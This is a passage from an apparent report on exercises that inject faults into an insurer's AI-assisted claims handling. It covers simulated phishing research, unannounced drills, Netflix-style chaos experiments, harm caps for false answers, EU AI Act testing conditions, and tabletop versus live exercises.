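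A pooled test also can't show how the provider would respond to a fault affecting all its customers. If five insurers each send 600 requests and one answer in twelve is wrong, the provider returns 250 bad answers. If it handles ten million requests that afternoon, the bad answers make up 0.0025% of the total. A monitor that tracks the overall error rate would almost certainly miss them, even if it would have caught the same fault across the whole service. The pooled test can check whether the provider monitors individual customers and how it handles their complaints. Testing its response to a service-wide fault would require a separate copy of the service or the consent of far more customers.

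## Unannounced drills and simulated phishing

Calling a drill "unannounced" can mean two things. Staff may not know when the drill will come, or they may not know that the event in front of them is a drill. Organisers may also score each person on the result, which is a separate decision, although all three often come together. Each makes an exercise more realistic in its own way and has its own cost:

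| What the organisers do | Realism it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the date | People pay their usual amount of attention | The drill may interrupt urgent work |
| Let people believe the event is real | People make the calls and decisions they would skip in a drill | Fear, wasted emergency work, and doubt about the next real event |
| Score each person | People have something to lose, as they may after a real mistake | Staff may hide errors and resent the testers |

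A company can use surprise, deception or scoring in a drill without using the other two. For example, it can tell staff to expect a fire alarm some time this month and announce the drill over a loudspeaker as the alarm rings. This hides the date but deceives nobody. Scoring adds realism only if people know about it beforehand. A secret score puts no pressure on them, though it can still cause resentment once they find out.

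Simulated phishing usually combines all three. Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In a simulation, a security team sends colleagues a harmless imitation, records who clicks, and often shows those people a training page.

### Whether people learn from being caught

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of one large company for 15 months and sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees saw a training page whenever they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. That half clicked 3,593 times in total, compared with 3,087 for the other half, so the training seems to have increased clicking.

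A false sense of security may explain this. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe. However, only 151 of the 1,000 employees who received the questionnaire completed it.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, each person received one simulated phishing email a month. If they clicked, a fifth of the staff saw only an error page, and the rest saw one of four kinds of training. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the group that saw only the error page.

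The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. Few staff paid much attention to the training; over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds.

A shorter study suggests that the reminder helps more than the lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake emails to each of 4,554 employees over six weeks. They looked at people who had fallen for at least one email, and counted how many fell for all three:

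| What employees received after a mistake | Fell for all three |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% |
| A training page | 0.7% |
| An email warning of compulsory training next time | 1.5% |

The warning worked about as well as the training page, even though it did not teach people anything about phishing. The percentages represent only about ten people, one person and two people, but the interviews were consistent with this result. Most interviewees who had seen the training page had not read it, and many valued the tests as a periodic reminder.

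Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 17 phishing tests of 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with about 9% for those who hadn't clicked. This is partly because some people are more prone to clicking than others. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raised the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked also saw a training page, so the estimate combines the effects of clicking and of seeing the page. The increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email.

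### A test that is also meant to teach

These results suggest several changes to the exercise, which the insurer also wants to use as training. Simulated phishing teaches only the people who fail, a median of 10% of staff per test at UC San Diego Health. If the exercise worked the same way, a claims handler who happened to check the affected claims would get no lesson and might miss the next fault. The insurer should therefore debrief all twelve handlers.

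The training should also wait until the exercise is over, because a message telling a handler "you have just accepted an altered route" would reveal the test to the whole room. The delay need not make the training less useful, since Lain and colleagues found that training offered the next morning worked as well as training offered immediately.

Comparing two exercises is harder. If the control team puts "pay at once" above a description of a collapsed ceiling in the first exercise and uses subtler errors in the second, the handlers' catch rate could fall even if they have improved. The team could prepare two sets of altered claims, give each set to half the handlers in the first exercise, and swap the sets in the second.

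Even then, the insurer probably couldn't tell whether the training had worked. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,700 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. The insurer has twelve handlers, so it should treat the exercise as a measurement and a reminder, and shouldn't claim that its handlers have learned if the second result is better.

On-screen warnings might help more than any lesson. In the 15-month study, warnings above the fake emails reduced clicks by about two-thirds, from 3,964 in the groups without warnings to 1,427 with a short warning and 1,289 with a detailed one. The company added these warnings only to its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. The insurer could still try flagging claims where the route and the summary don't seem to match.

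### Anger and fear after deceptive tests

On 14 December 2020, employees of GoDaddy, a US company that registers web addresses, received an email offering a $650 holiday bonus and asking them to fill in their details by the end of the week. Two days later, about 500 people who had clicked learned that they had failed a phishing test and would have to retake a training course. The Copper Courier's *GoDaddy Employees Were Told They Were Getting a Holiday Bonus* (2020) also reports that the company had laid off or reassigned hundreds of employees during the pandemic.

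According to CBS News' *GoDaddy apologizes for "insensitive" phishing email offering bonuses to employees*, GoDaddy apologised and said it needed to be more sensitive, but defended the test as an imitation of real attacks. Three months earlier, Tribune Publishing, a US newspaper group, had apologised for a similar test that offered fake bonuses of up to $10,000.

The tests were realistic, since real criminals use such offers, but the employers could have used a parcel delivery or a shared document instead. A fake notice that handlers will lose their jobs to the model would get their attention, but the insurer can likewise run its exercise without one.

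In *Phishing attacks*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that phishing simulations erode trust between employees and security staff, and that punishing people for clicking "starts to resemble entrapment". It tells organisations to consult their HR department first and to count how many people report a fake email as well as how many click. As an alternative, it mentions having staff write their own phishing emails to learn how the tricks work.

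The evidence on trust is weaker than this advice might suggest. CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, cautions that some claims about damage to trust and reporting "have not been directly tested". Most of the 25 employees whom Lain and colleagues interviewed liked the tests, but they had volunteered for the interviews and their employer had run such tests for years. In the 15-month study, employees kept reporting suspicious emails at a steady rate.

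School-shooting drills show that deception can be much worse when people fear for their lives. NEA Today (2020), a US teachers' union magazine, describes a 2013 drill in which a hooded man pointed a gun at teachers' heads and shouted "bang". One teacher left in tears. A school psychologist told the magazine that unannounced drills can trigger past trauma, or frighten people instead of preparing them.

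The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025), a review for the US Congress, found that research on the drills' mental health effects was limited and mixed. Some studies found that drills made people feel better prepared, and others found more fear or distress. The review still recommends that states ban deception and highly realistic simulations in these drills. Where states don't act, it recommends that school districts ban them and announce every drill before it begins. Under that wording, a school could still withhold the date until shortly beforehand. According to CALÓ News, only about half of schools notify students or parents in advance.

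The review treats schools as fundamentally different from other workplaces, and a wrong route on a claims screen threatens nobody's life, so we can learn little about AI exercises from the findings on fear. The distinction between hiding a drill's date and faking an emergency still applies, because the insurer can hide the date without faking an emergency.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping an AI exercise secret has five steps:

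1. The insurer wants to know how many wrong routes its handlers catch on an ordinary day.
2. Handlers who expect wrong routes check claims more carefully than usual.
3. More careful checking catches more wrong routes.
4. An announced exercise therefore makes the handlers look better than they are, and the insurer may drop other safeguards because of the result.
5. Only a secret exercise avoids this.

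Announcing the exercise could greatly distort its results. Suppose each handler normally checks ten of 50 claims closely, but checks 30 closely after an announcement. If a close check always reveals a wrong route and a glance never does, the handlers would catch about ten of the 50 altered routes on an ordinary day and about 30 in the announced exercise.

The first step applies only to some exercises. If the insurer wants to know whether the off switch works or whether reports reach the right person, it can announce the date with little loss to the test. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), a post by its security team, proposes this kind of drill for phishing. An email labelled as a phishing drill asks the recipient to report it, and the organisers time the first report and count the rest. At the insurer, a claim could be labelled "drill: please report this route". This would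 test the reporting chain, but not whether anyone notices a wrong route.

The second step is plausible. The EU's rules for secret penetration tests of banks rest on the same assumption, and Lain and colleagues gave it as their reason for not telling participants about their study in advance. But none of these phishing studies compared people who knew the date of a test with people who didn't, so they don't show how large the effect is.

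The last step is the weakest, because the insurer can hide an exercise's date without hiding that it runs exercises. In both the 15-month study and the hospital trial, staff knew that their employer sometimes sent fake emails. Even so, 32% of employees in the first study and 56% in the second clicked at least once. Knowing this may have made them somewhat more careful, but it didn't keep everyone on guard for months.

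### When the next fault is real

Secrecy might also lead handlers to distrust a sound model after the exercise. With the model, they normally sort 600 claims in an afternoon, each handler taking 4.8 minutes per claim. If sorting by hand takes six minutes and they ignore the model on half their claims, they would finish about 533 and leave 67 for the next day.

Google complains that phishing tests swamp its security staff with thousands of needless reports. At the company in the 15-month study, about half of the 7,191 reports of ordinary emails were of harmless messages, but automatic filtering left only about 1.5 reports a day for people to examine. The insurer has no such filter for reports of odd routes, so a senior handler would have to check each one.

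Staff might also dismiss a real fault as a test. Some people Lain and colleagues interviewed thought most phishing emails at work were tests and that failing them had few consequences. One had opened two emails despite being "100% sure" they were bad. Others mistook a test for a real attack that the company's software had blocked.

If the insurer secretly altered live answers four times a year and the model really failed once, a handler who noticed odd routes would be right to suspect a test four times out of five. The insurer can avoid this by running exercises only in its replica of the claims system and telling the handlers so. They would then know that any odd route in live work was not a test. The insurer would have to withdraw that assurance before injecting faults into live work.

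Lost goodwill could be the most harmful result, because the insurer depends on handlers to report faults that its monitors miss. Suppose each of the twelve handlers independently has a 20% chance of reporting a real fault on a given afternoon. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. If resentment or fear of blame halves each person's chance, that falls to 72%. The phishing studies don't show that secret tests have an effect this large, but the insurer would have little warning if a test did reduce reporting this much.

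### A monthly session with an unknown fault

The insurer could reduce these risks by getting general consent in advance, announcing a window but not the exact time, not scoring individuals, and disclosing the drill promptly afterward.

The insurer would ask handlers for consent before running any drills. Once a year, it would tell them that sessions in the replica may contain altered answers, and explain what it records and who can see the results. Handlers could decline and do other work. Some may not feel free to refuse their employer, so someone other than their manager should collect their replies.

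The employees in the 15-month study knew that tests happened, but they gave no informed consent to the study and received no debriefing. In the six-week study, the researchers had ethical approval to proceed without consent. The company emailed participants afterwards to explain the study and gave them 60 days to withdraw. Of the 4,554 participants, 14 withdrew, which may mean that few objected or that few read the email.

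The insurer could hold a replica session one afternoon a month, with the control team using a random draw to give each session a one-in-four chance of containing a fault. Handlers would know the odds but not the result. Because each draw is independent, the team could reveal a fault straight afterwards without giving away anything about the next session. The insurer could expect three faults a year on average, with about a 3% chance (0.75¹²) of having none in a given year.

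The sessions would take 576 hours of handlers' time a year, most of it on afternoons without a fault. The insurer can use those afternoons to check whether knowing the window has made handlers unusually suspicious. Handlers normally change about 36 of 600 routes. If they change 60 when nothing is wrong, the insurer should expect its exercises to overstate how vigilant handlers are on ordinary days.

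All twelve handlers should take part at the same time, since a second group would hear about the fault from the first. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, divided participants into 30 groups partly to stop colleagues from warning one another, but twelve people on one claims floor can't be separated that way.

The exercise would lose little by dropping individual scores, because four wrong routes per handler are too few to rank anyone. The control team still has to log who opened which claim, but it could replace names with codes, report only group totals, and delete the list linking codes to names after the debriefing. Handlers could see their own results in private if they wanted to.

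Prizes are unlikely to increase reporting. Lain and colleagues found that promising employees a box of chocolates didn't. In the 15-month study, employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, although they may have been keener to report in the first place. A handler who reports an odd route should at least find out what came of it.

The control team should disclose the drill to everyone in person at 17:00 the same day, instead of emailing those who failed two days later. *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020), a review of earlier research, notes that most employees felt shocked, surprised or even angry with themselves when they learned they had fallen for a fake email. After asking the handlers what they noticed, the team could therefore start with the group's result and explain why the errors were hard to spot. It should also give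 them the correct route for every altered claim, because a handler may have taken a wrong route as guidance for similar claims.

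## Limiting harm when customers are exposed to injected faults

The blast radius of an experiment is the set of users, transactions and systems that it can affect. Organisers try to keep the blast radius small, and they set an abort criterion to end the experiment early if something goes wrong. Both precautions are easier to apply when the fault is obvious, such as a film failing to start, than when a customer receives a believable wrong answer.

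### How Netflix contains an experiment

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe ChAP, the platform that Netflix uses to test faults on real viewers. To find out whether people can still watch films when the bookmarks service fails, ChAP works like this:

1. An engineer names the service to break, the service that calls it, and the share of users to expose, here 1%.
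2. ChAP starts two small copies of the calling service. If that service normally runs on 180 servers, each copy gets two.
3. It assigns 1% of active users at random to an experiment group and another 1% to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy.
4. In the experiment group, every call to the bookmarks service fails.
5. A separate program counts successful and failed video starts in both groups and reports to ChAP every second. If the experiment group is doing much worse, ChAP stops the experiment.
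6. At the end, ChAP returns everyone to the normal servers, deletes the copies and runs a more careful statistical comparison.

ChAP needs the separate counter because Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is typically five minutes old. ChAP also limits concurrent experiments to a combined 5% of the traffic in any region. It runs them only on weekdays between nine and five, and never while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region.

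A companion program chooses many of the experiments and rejects those it classifies as unsafe, such as breaking a service that has no fallback. Netflix therefore exposes customers mainly to faults that it expects them not to notice.

The automatic stop can miss faults that harm customers. One faulty device that keeps retrying can produce a burst of errors, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error threshold substantially. A fault that affects only one brand of television can also go undetected in the count of video starts, even if nobody with that brand can watch anything. Netflix could include more of those viewers in its experiments but has been reluctant to expose a larger share of them to faults.

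### When stopping the experiment doesn't stop the harm

Once ChAP stops an experiment, a viewer can press play again. Payment failures are harder to recover from, according to InfoQ's September 2026 article *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, which describes systems at unnamed companies. One company's nightly job settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds. Engineers simulated the loss of its server after 58 seconds, which left 14,000 transactions marked as started, although the clearing house had no record of them. The recovery software recognised only finished and unstarted transactions, so staff spent six hours repairing the records by hand.

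The same case shows why a percentage can understate the blast radius: a single server may be a tiny part of the system and still handle thousands of payments. InfoQ therefore recommends choosing targets by the risk to transactions, starting with services such as the one that writes audit logs.

Wrong answers from an AI model create similar problems:

- **They outlast the fault.** Switching off the injection proxy restores the next answer, but it doesn't recall a payment or a letter. A false summary can also stay in the customer's file, where another handler or a model may rely on it months later.
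- **The harm can appear late.** If the insurer pays a burst-pipe claim without an inspection, nobody may find the rotting floor until the customer has spent the money.
- **The abort criterion may never trigger.** A criterion based on errors, delays or completed requests would not register a wrong route, so the experiment would continue.

Injected faults can also harm people outside the exposed group. If the insurer closes one tenant's claim without finding the leak, the water may damage the flat below.

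The control team can instead use its list of altered answers to count how many the reviewers have passed unchanged, and abort the exercise when that count reaches a set limit.

### An hour with 10,000 requests

Suppose a much larger insurer uses an assistant that drafts 10,000 answers to customers an hour, and staff review each one before it goes out. An experiment exposes 1% of the requests, makes 30% of those answers wrong, and reviewers catch 65% of the wrong ones:

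| Step | Calculation | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Requests exposed | 10,000 × 1% | 100 |
| Answers made wrong | 100 × 30% | 30 |
| Caught by reviewers | 30 × 65% | 19.5 |
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 30 × 35% | 10.5 |

The catch rate is the least certain of these numbers. If it were between 50% and 78%, as in the error-seeding example, about 7 to 15 wrong answers an hour would reach customers.

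Altered answers would keep reaching customers after the abort criterion was met. If the count of missed errors takes five minutes to update, a person takes five minutes to respond, and altered answers already waiting for review take ten minutes to clear, the total delay is 20 minutes.

Next, the insurer needs a cap on mistakes, which it could base on how many it can correct the same day. Two employees who can each correct three answers an hour, including a call to the customer, could correct 20 in under three and a half hours.

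With a cap of 20, the experiment has to stop before the count reaches 20. The team should assume the worst about the reviewers, since they might catch nothing during the delay:

trigger = cap − (altered answers per hour × delay in hours) = 20 − (30 × 1/3) = 10

At the expected rate, ten wrong answers would get through in about 57 minutes, and three or four more would follow during the delay, for a total of about 14. An automatic stop with a count that updates every second would cut the delay to about ten minutes, so the team could set the trigger at 15.

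The calculation uses averages, and the counter could fail. The proxy could therefore also switch itself off after altering 40 answers, whatever the counter showed. At most 40 wrong answers could then reach customers, even if reviewers caught none.

The team should measure the delay in rerouting traffic instead of trusting the settings. In one of InfoQ's cases, engineers expected traffic to move away from a stopped server within 60 seconds, but it took 93 because other software had stored the old address. At 400 transactions a second, about 37,000 requests went to the stopped server.

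An experiment can select either requests or customers to expose to faults. ChAP selects users, which makes it easy to list everyone affected. But a customer who asked five questions in this experiment would have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one wrong draft. The insurer could select customers as ChAP does, then alter at most one answer for each.

### What a small experiment can't show

Suppose the insurer wants to know whether customers complain about the wrong answers. Normally 2% of requests lead to a complaint within a week. If a third of the customers who received wrong answers complained, the rate in the exposed group would rise to about 5.5%. The insurer would need about 365 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

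Exposing 1% of requests would provide that many in under four hours, and exposing 0.1% would take about 37 hours. In both cases, about 38 wrong answers would reach customers. Gaikwad writes in the draft on test methods that "evidence accumulates with requests rather than with time". A smaller share gives the team longer to react, but the same number of people must receive wrong answers before the test is conclusive.

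The cap of 20 allows about 190 exposed requests, which would give the insurer only a 56% chance of detecting the rise in complaints. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that customers hadn't noticed.

Some effects appear only when the fault affects every request. If correcting an answer takes an extra five minutes, the small experiment adds about 98 minutes of work an hour, which two reviewers could absorb. If the fault affected all 10,000 requests, reviewers would have to correct 1,950 answers an hour, and the insurer would need about 163 more people. Reviewers would probably start to rush, so the catch rate would fall below 65%. Multiplying the small experiment's 10.5 errors by 100 would therefore underestimate the damage.

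The insurer can test that overload without involving customers by having a small team handle a full workload in a staging replica where 30% of the answers are wrong.

### The dispute over production

*Principles of Chaos Engineering* "strongly prefers" experiments on production traffic, because systems behave differently depending on their environment and how people use them. It accepts some short-term harm to customers but makes engineers responsible for minimising and containing it.

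Practitioners are less united. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* found several who would rather use a replica or another isolated environment, and others who saw testing in production as the method's real benefit. The review concludes that production is generally preferable if the team can control the injection. Regulated firms have taken up the idea too. The speakers in the USENIX talk *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution* include a manager at Bradesco, a Brazilian bank.

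Gaikwad's IETF draft, by contrast, requires test environments to be isolated from production traffic, because the faults would otherwise expose users to "unsafe, ungrounded, or incorrectly refused responses". It also forbids any connection that would let someone trigger faults from the systems that control production.

The draft adopts its reasoning from an older IETF document about testing network equipment, *Applicability Statement for RFC 2544* (Bradner, Dubray and colleagues, 2012), which gives two reasons for keeping such tests in a laboratory. The tests deliberately overload equipment, which can harm other people's traffic, and that traffic makes the test results unreliable.

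The concern about harm also applies to AI answers, but the concern about reliable results depends on what the team is testing. Gaikwad's procedures measure a monitor, so every trial needs the same conditions. A chaos experiment tests whether a whole service copes with real conditions, so removing the irregular traffic would remove part of the test. Bradner and colleagues don't reject all measurement on live networks, and they point out that a separate IETF group develops methods for it.

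The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. The insurer can calibrate its monitor in isolation or on shadow traffic, but it may still need production to test whether switching to a second provider works at a busy time. False content is the hard case because the main defence is human attention, which may differ when people are handling real claims.

One compromise is to show false answers to reviewers but not to customers. The control team would alter a draft, let the reviewer review it, and hold the result until someone had compared it with the original. In the 10,000-request example, the team would check 30 answers an hour and correct about ten. If it missed one in every 50 that needed correcting, a wrong answer would reach a customer about once every five hours.

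This would fail if a reviewer phoned the customer straight away, and it can't protect users of a chatbot that answers without review.

### Giving customers worse answers on purpose

The case for accepting some harm is that an experiment can help reduce the errors customers already receive. If the large insurer's model normally gets 5% of answers wrong and reviewers catch 65% of them, 175 wrong answers reach customers every hour. Suppose an experiment that sends customers 14 more wrong answers leads to a better review screen, which raises the catch rate to 70%. Customers would then receive 25 fewer wrong answers an hour, which would offset the 14 extra ones in about 34 minutes.

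This calculation matters only if the insurer had to test in production to find the problem with the screen, and an afternoon of testing in a replica would probably have revealed it. The calculation also adds up errors across different people, though a customer whose claim went wrong gains little from a better screen next month. Unlike an ordinary model mistake, the error is also deliberate, because the insurer knows the right answer and sends the wrong one.

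**Consent** would remove much of that objection. The experiment measures whether reviewers notice errors, so customers can know about it as long as the reviewers don't know which customers agreed. A sentence deep in the terms of service would not be enough, because few people would read it or understand what they were accepting. Volunteers may read their answers more carefully than other customers, so the insurer shouldn't use their complaints to predict everyone else's. Employees who hold policies could volunteer first, provided they felt free to refuse.

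**Reversibility** depends on the kind of error as well as on the software. If the experiment unnecessarily sends a simple claim to a loss adjuster, the insurer can pay it the next day with interest. If the experiment pays a claim too quickly, the insurer can let the customer keep the money, but it still has to inspect a damaged ceiling that might fall. Wrongly telling a customer that the policy doesn't cover a leaking roof is worse, because the customer may give up on the claim and leave the roof unrepaired.

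Compensation should not depend on the customer noticing the mistake. The control team has a list of the affected customers, so it can contact them all and pay an amount agreed before the run. Money can make up for a late payment or a wasted phone call, but it doesn't justify a risk of injury.

Some services should never give customers false answers for an exercise, even with consent and compensation. Medical advice is the clearest case, because a patient may take a wrong dose before anyone can correct it. The same applies to emergency calls, advice to people in crisis, instructions about gas or electricity, and legal advice shortly before a deadline that a court won't extend. These services could run exercises without live customers, as in the medical trials that gave clinicians deliberately wrong AI suggestions about stored X-rays and written cases.

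### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act regulates "testing in real world conditions", and a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus widened those rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the changes. In the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 60 lets providers test high-risk AI systems before putting them on the market or into service. The article already covered the uses listed in Annex III, such as pricing life and health insurance, and the amendment adds products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, including vehicles and aircraft.

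The original insurer's experiment falls outside this scheme, so Articles 60 and 60a neither forbid nor authorise it. The insurer might count as a provider because it built its own claims system around a rented model, but that system is already in use, and Annex III doesn't list the sorting of household claims.

A life insurer that wanted to try a new pricing model on real applicants before launch couldn't avoid the rules by describing the trial as research. Article 2(8), as reproduced by ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws, exempts research and testing before launch, but not real-world testing.

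The conditions for these tests are still a useful model for an experiment that they don't cover:

- Under the EU AI Act's *Article 61*, participants must learn the test's purpose, expected duration and possible inconvenience before they agree. The organiser must also tell them how to have an AI decision reversed or disregarded, and give them a dated copy of their consent.
- Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it, and can ask the organiser to delete their personal data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60*, a law firm's copy of the provision.
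- The same article requires qualified people to oversee the test, and outputs that someone can "effectively" reverse and disregard.
- For Annex III systems, the provider must register a summary of the test plan and report any suspension or early end. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the required entries.

An insurer that couldn't reverse its altered answers would fail the third of these conditions, whatever its customers had signed.

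Other rules apply even where the AI Act doesn't. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and a false summary in a customer's file is inaccurate. Contracts and consumer law may give customers a claim if the insurer wrongly refuses or delays a payment. According to InfoQ, payment-card security standards and most banking regulations require formal approval before anyone deliberately degrades a live system. InfoQ recommends treating each experiment as a change request, partly because engineers then have to write down the system's normal state and the condition for stopping.

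### Before the run

A delay or an error usually ends when the fault ends, while false content can keep causing harm. The insurer should therefore approve them separately:

| Check | Delays and errors | False content |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Replica first, then production | Replica; in production, only if the team holds altered decisions or affected customers have agreed |
| First target | A service that customers can do without | Low-value decisions that the insurer can fully reverse |
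| Exposure | At most 1% of customers, with a limit across all experiments | A fixed number of altered answers, and no more than one per customer |
| Exclusions | Emergencies, urgent payments, imminent deadlines | The same, plus medical, legal and safety advice, and people in crisis |
| Abort criterion | Failed requests, waiting time or the age of the oldest unfinished transaction | Altered answers that pass review, or any sign of danger to a person |
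| Stopping | Automatic, with the delay measured in a rehearsal | The same, plus a proxy that switches itself off at its own limit |
| Hours | When engineers are at work | When reviewers and staff who can correct mistakes are also at work |
| Consent | General notice, after legal advice | Specific written consent from any customer who may receive a false answer |
| Clean-up | Find and finish interrupted transactions | Correct every altered answer, file, letter and payment, and clear stored copies |
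| Follow-up | Until no transaction remains unresolved | Until the period for disputes or hidden damage has passed |
| Compensation | For measurable losses | Agreed before the run and paid without waiting for a complaint |
| Approval | Service owner and operations manager | The same, plus compliance, legal and a senior manager outside the team running the test |

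## Live injection compared with discussion-based exercises

A tabletop exercise needs none of these precautions, because managers talking around a table can't send a customer a wrong answer. The insurer therefore needs a good reason to go further. The usual argument for injecting real faults is:

1. People in a discussion can bring up only what they know.
2. Many failures start in connections that nobody knows about.
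3. Therefore, only a real fault will reveal those failures.

### What people at a table know

The first premise is less true of a group than of each person in it. If eight managers attend and each independently has a 30% chance of knowing about any given program that depends on the model, at least one of them will know about 94% of the programs (1 − 0.7⁸). *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) describes this pooling of knowledge as a strength of tabletops, which bring several agencies together to compare what each can do and find the gaps. But the managers' knowledge won't be independent. If an engineer connected a program to the model, told nobody and then left, all eight may be unaware of it.

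The premise holds better for behaviour. Nobody at the table knows how many of 50 wrong routes the twelve handlers would catch, even if a handler sincerely says they read every summary before accepting a route.

The evidence for the second premise is mostly anecdotal. Google published examples of hidden dependencies that its disaster tests revealed, but no count of them. Other live tests have found many problems that weren't hidden. The UK's secret penetration tests, for example, found that staff at some firms kept passwords in spreadsheets, which at least those staff must have known.

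The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, because some unknown connections leave records. The insurer's gateway log shows which programs called the model last month, and the insurer can ask its suppliers whether their software uses the same model.

A replica is less useful for this purpose, since engineers who don't know about a connection will probably leave it out. This is a good reason to cause some faults in production. Even in production, a fault at the insurer's own gateway can't reveal connections that run through other suppliers, such as the one behind its fraud scores.

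The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a real fault in production can reveal some connections that discussions and records miss. The insurer has a better reason to run a live exercise, because it needs to measure how many wrong answers its handlers catch. That reason doesn't depend on hidden connections, and the insurer can do most of the measurement on a replica.

### Decisions that don't need a fault

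Some of the hardest decisions in a model failure have little to do with the software. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants discussed two questions that injecting faults into a real model would not have helped them answer: when such attacks become a national crisis, and whether a government should act against a developer it had publicly supported.

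The insurer has smaller decisions of the same kind, such as whether to reopen three weeks of paid claims and what to tell its regulator. Other decisions involve several firms. Suppose ten insurers lose the same provider, and the backup provider can handle only 60% of their requests. The insurers could agree beforehand, with competition lawyers present, to put claims from people with no habitable home first. Injecting a fault at one insurer would not create that shortage.

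Emergency planners can include such decisions in a live exercise too, but injecting the fault adds little because a card can give managers the facts they need. The card can also leave managers to decide whether there is a problem, for example by stating that "three handlers have reported odd routes" instead of "the model has become unreliable".

Discussions can also involve a whole sector without anyone having to coordinate access to dozens of live systems.

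Another objection to injection is that it finds only the faults that someone chose to inject. Tabletops have the same limitation, since somebody writes the scenario, but a discussion can cover several scenarios in an afternoon, while a live exercise may have time for only one or two. However, an injected fault can have consequences that nobody planned. At Google, engineers overwhelmed the cafés after the login systems failed, an effect that no scenario writer had needed to anticipate.

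### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from emergency medicine. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two one-day exercises a week apart, both using a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals. The first was a tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders. In the second, ambulance services sent details of 187 simulated casualties to hospitals in real time, and hospital staff practised triage and planned the casualties' care. Two months later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena.

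Skryabina and colleagues surveyed staff who had responded to the attack and asked whether the exercises had made a difference to their ability to respond:

| Exercises attended | People | Credited the tabletop | Credited the operations-based exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop only | 5 | 2 | – |
| Operations-based only | 20 | – | 19 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 5 of 13 | 24 of 28 |

Among the eight people who attended both exercises, the gap is only two people, although the totals, 38% for the tabletop and 86% for the operations-based exercise, seem to favour the latter strongly. The tabletop was mainly for commanders, while most survey respondents had worked in operational roles during the attack, so they may have found the operations-based exercise more relevant to their jobs. The operations-based scenario also included a suicide bombing.

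Skryabina and colleagues rely on self-reports from staff, though they claim "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Staff who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training than those who had not, but the two groups rated their own performance about the same.

The interviews show more clearly what the operations-based exercise added. One hospital worker said that officials would not have used the new plan on the night of the bombing without the confidence they had gained from that exercise. Others described fixing basic problems with blood supplies beforehand. Similarly, an hour of sorting claims by hand could show whether the insurer's fallback plan is realistic.

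### Thin evidence from other exercises

Other studies offer only partial comparisons. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a 2025 review, cites an experiment in which 40 nursing students trained for a bioterrorism attack through either simulation or workshops. Both groups improved, but the simulation group did better on practical skills and remembered more. However, the experiment did not include tabletop exercises or experienced staff.

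*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss pharmacies that each held two exercises at least four months apart. On average, they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first exercise and 84% in the second, and the time they took to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to five. But after the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its own. These plans may explain much of the gain, and a tabletop exercise might have prompted the same planning.

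Reviews of the field show how little researchers have measured:

- Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of tabletops for ambulance and other emergency staff. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour and three measured wider results. Only one was a randomised trial.
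- Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, reviewed 15 studies, most of them about tabletops. Ten described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.
- Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, covered 29 papers on drills, tabletops, functional exercises and full-scale exercises. They found benefits and limits in every type. Many of the studies relied on questionnaires.

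*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014) notes that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 but still had little systematic data for comparing its programmes.

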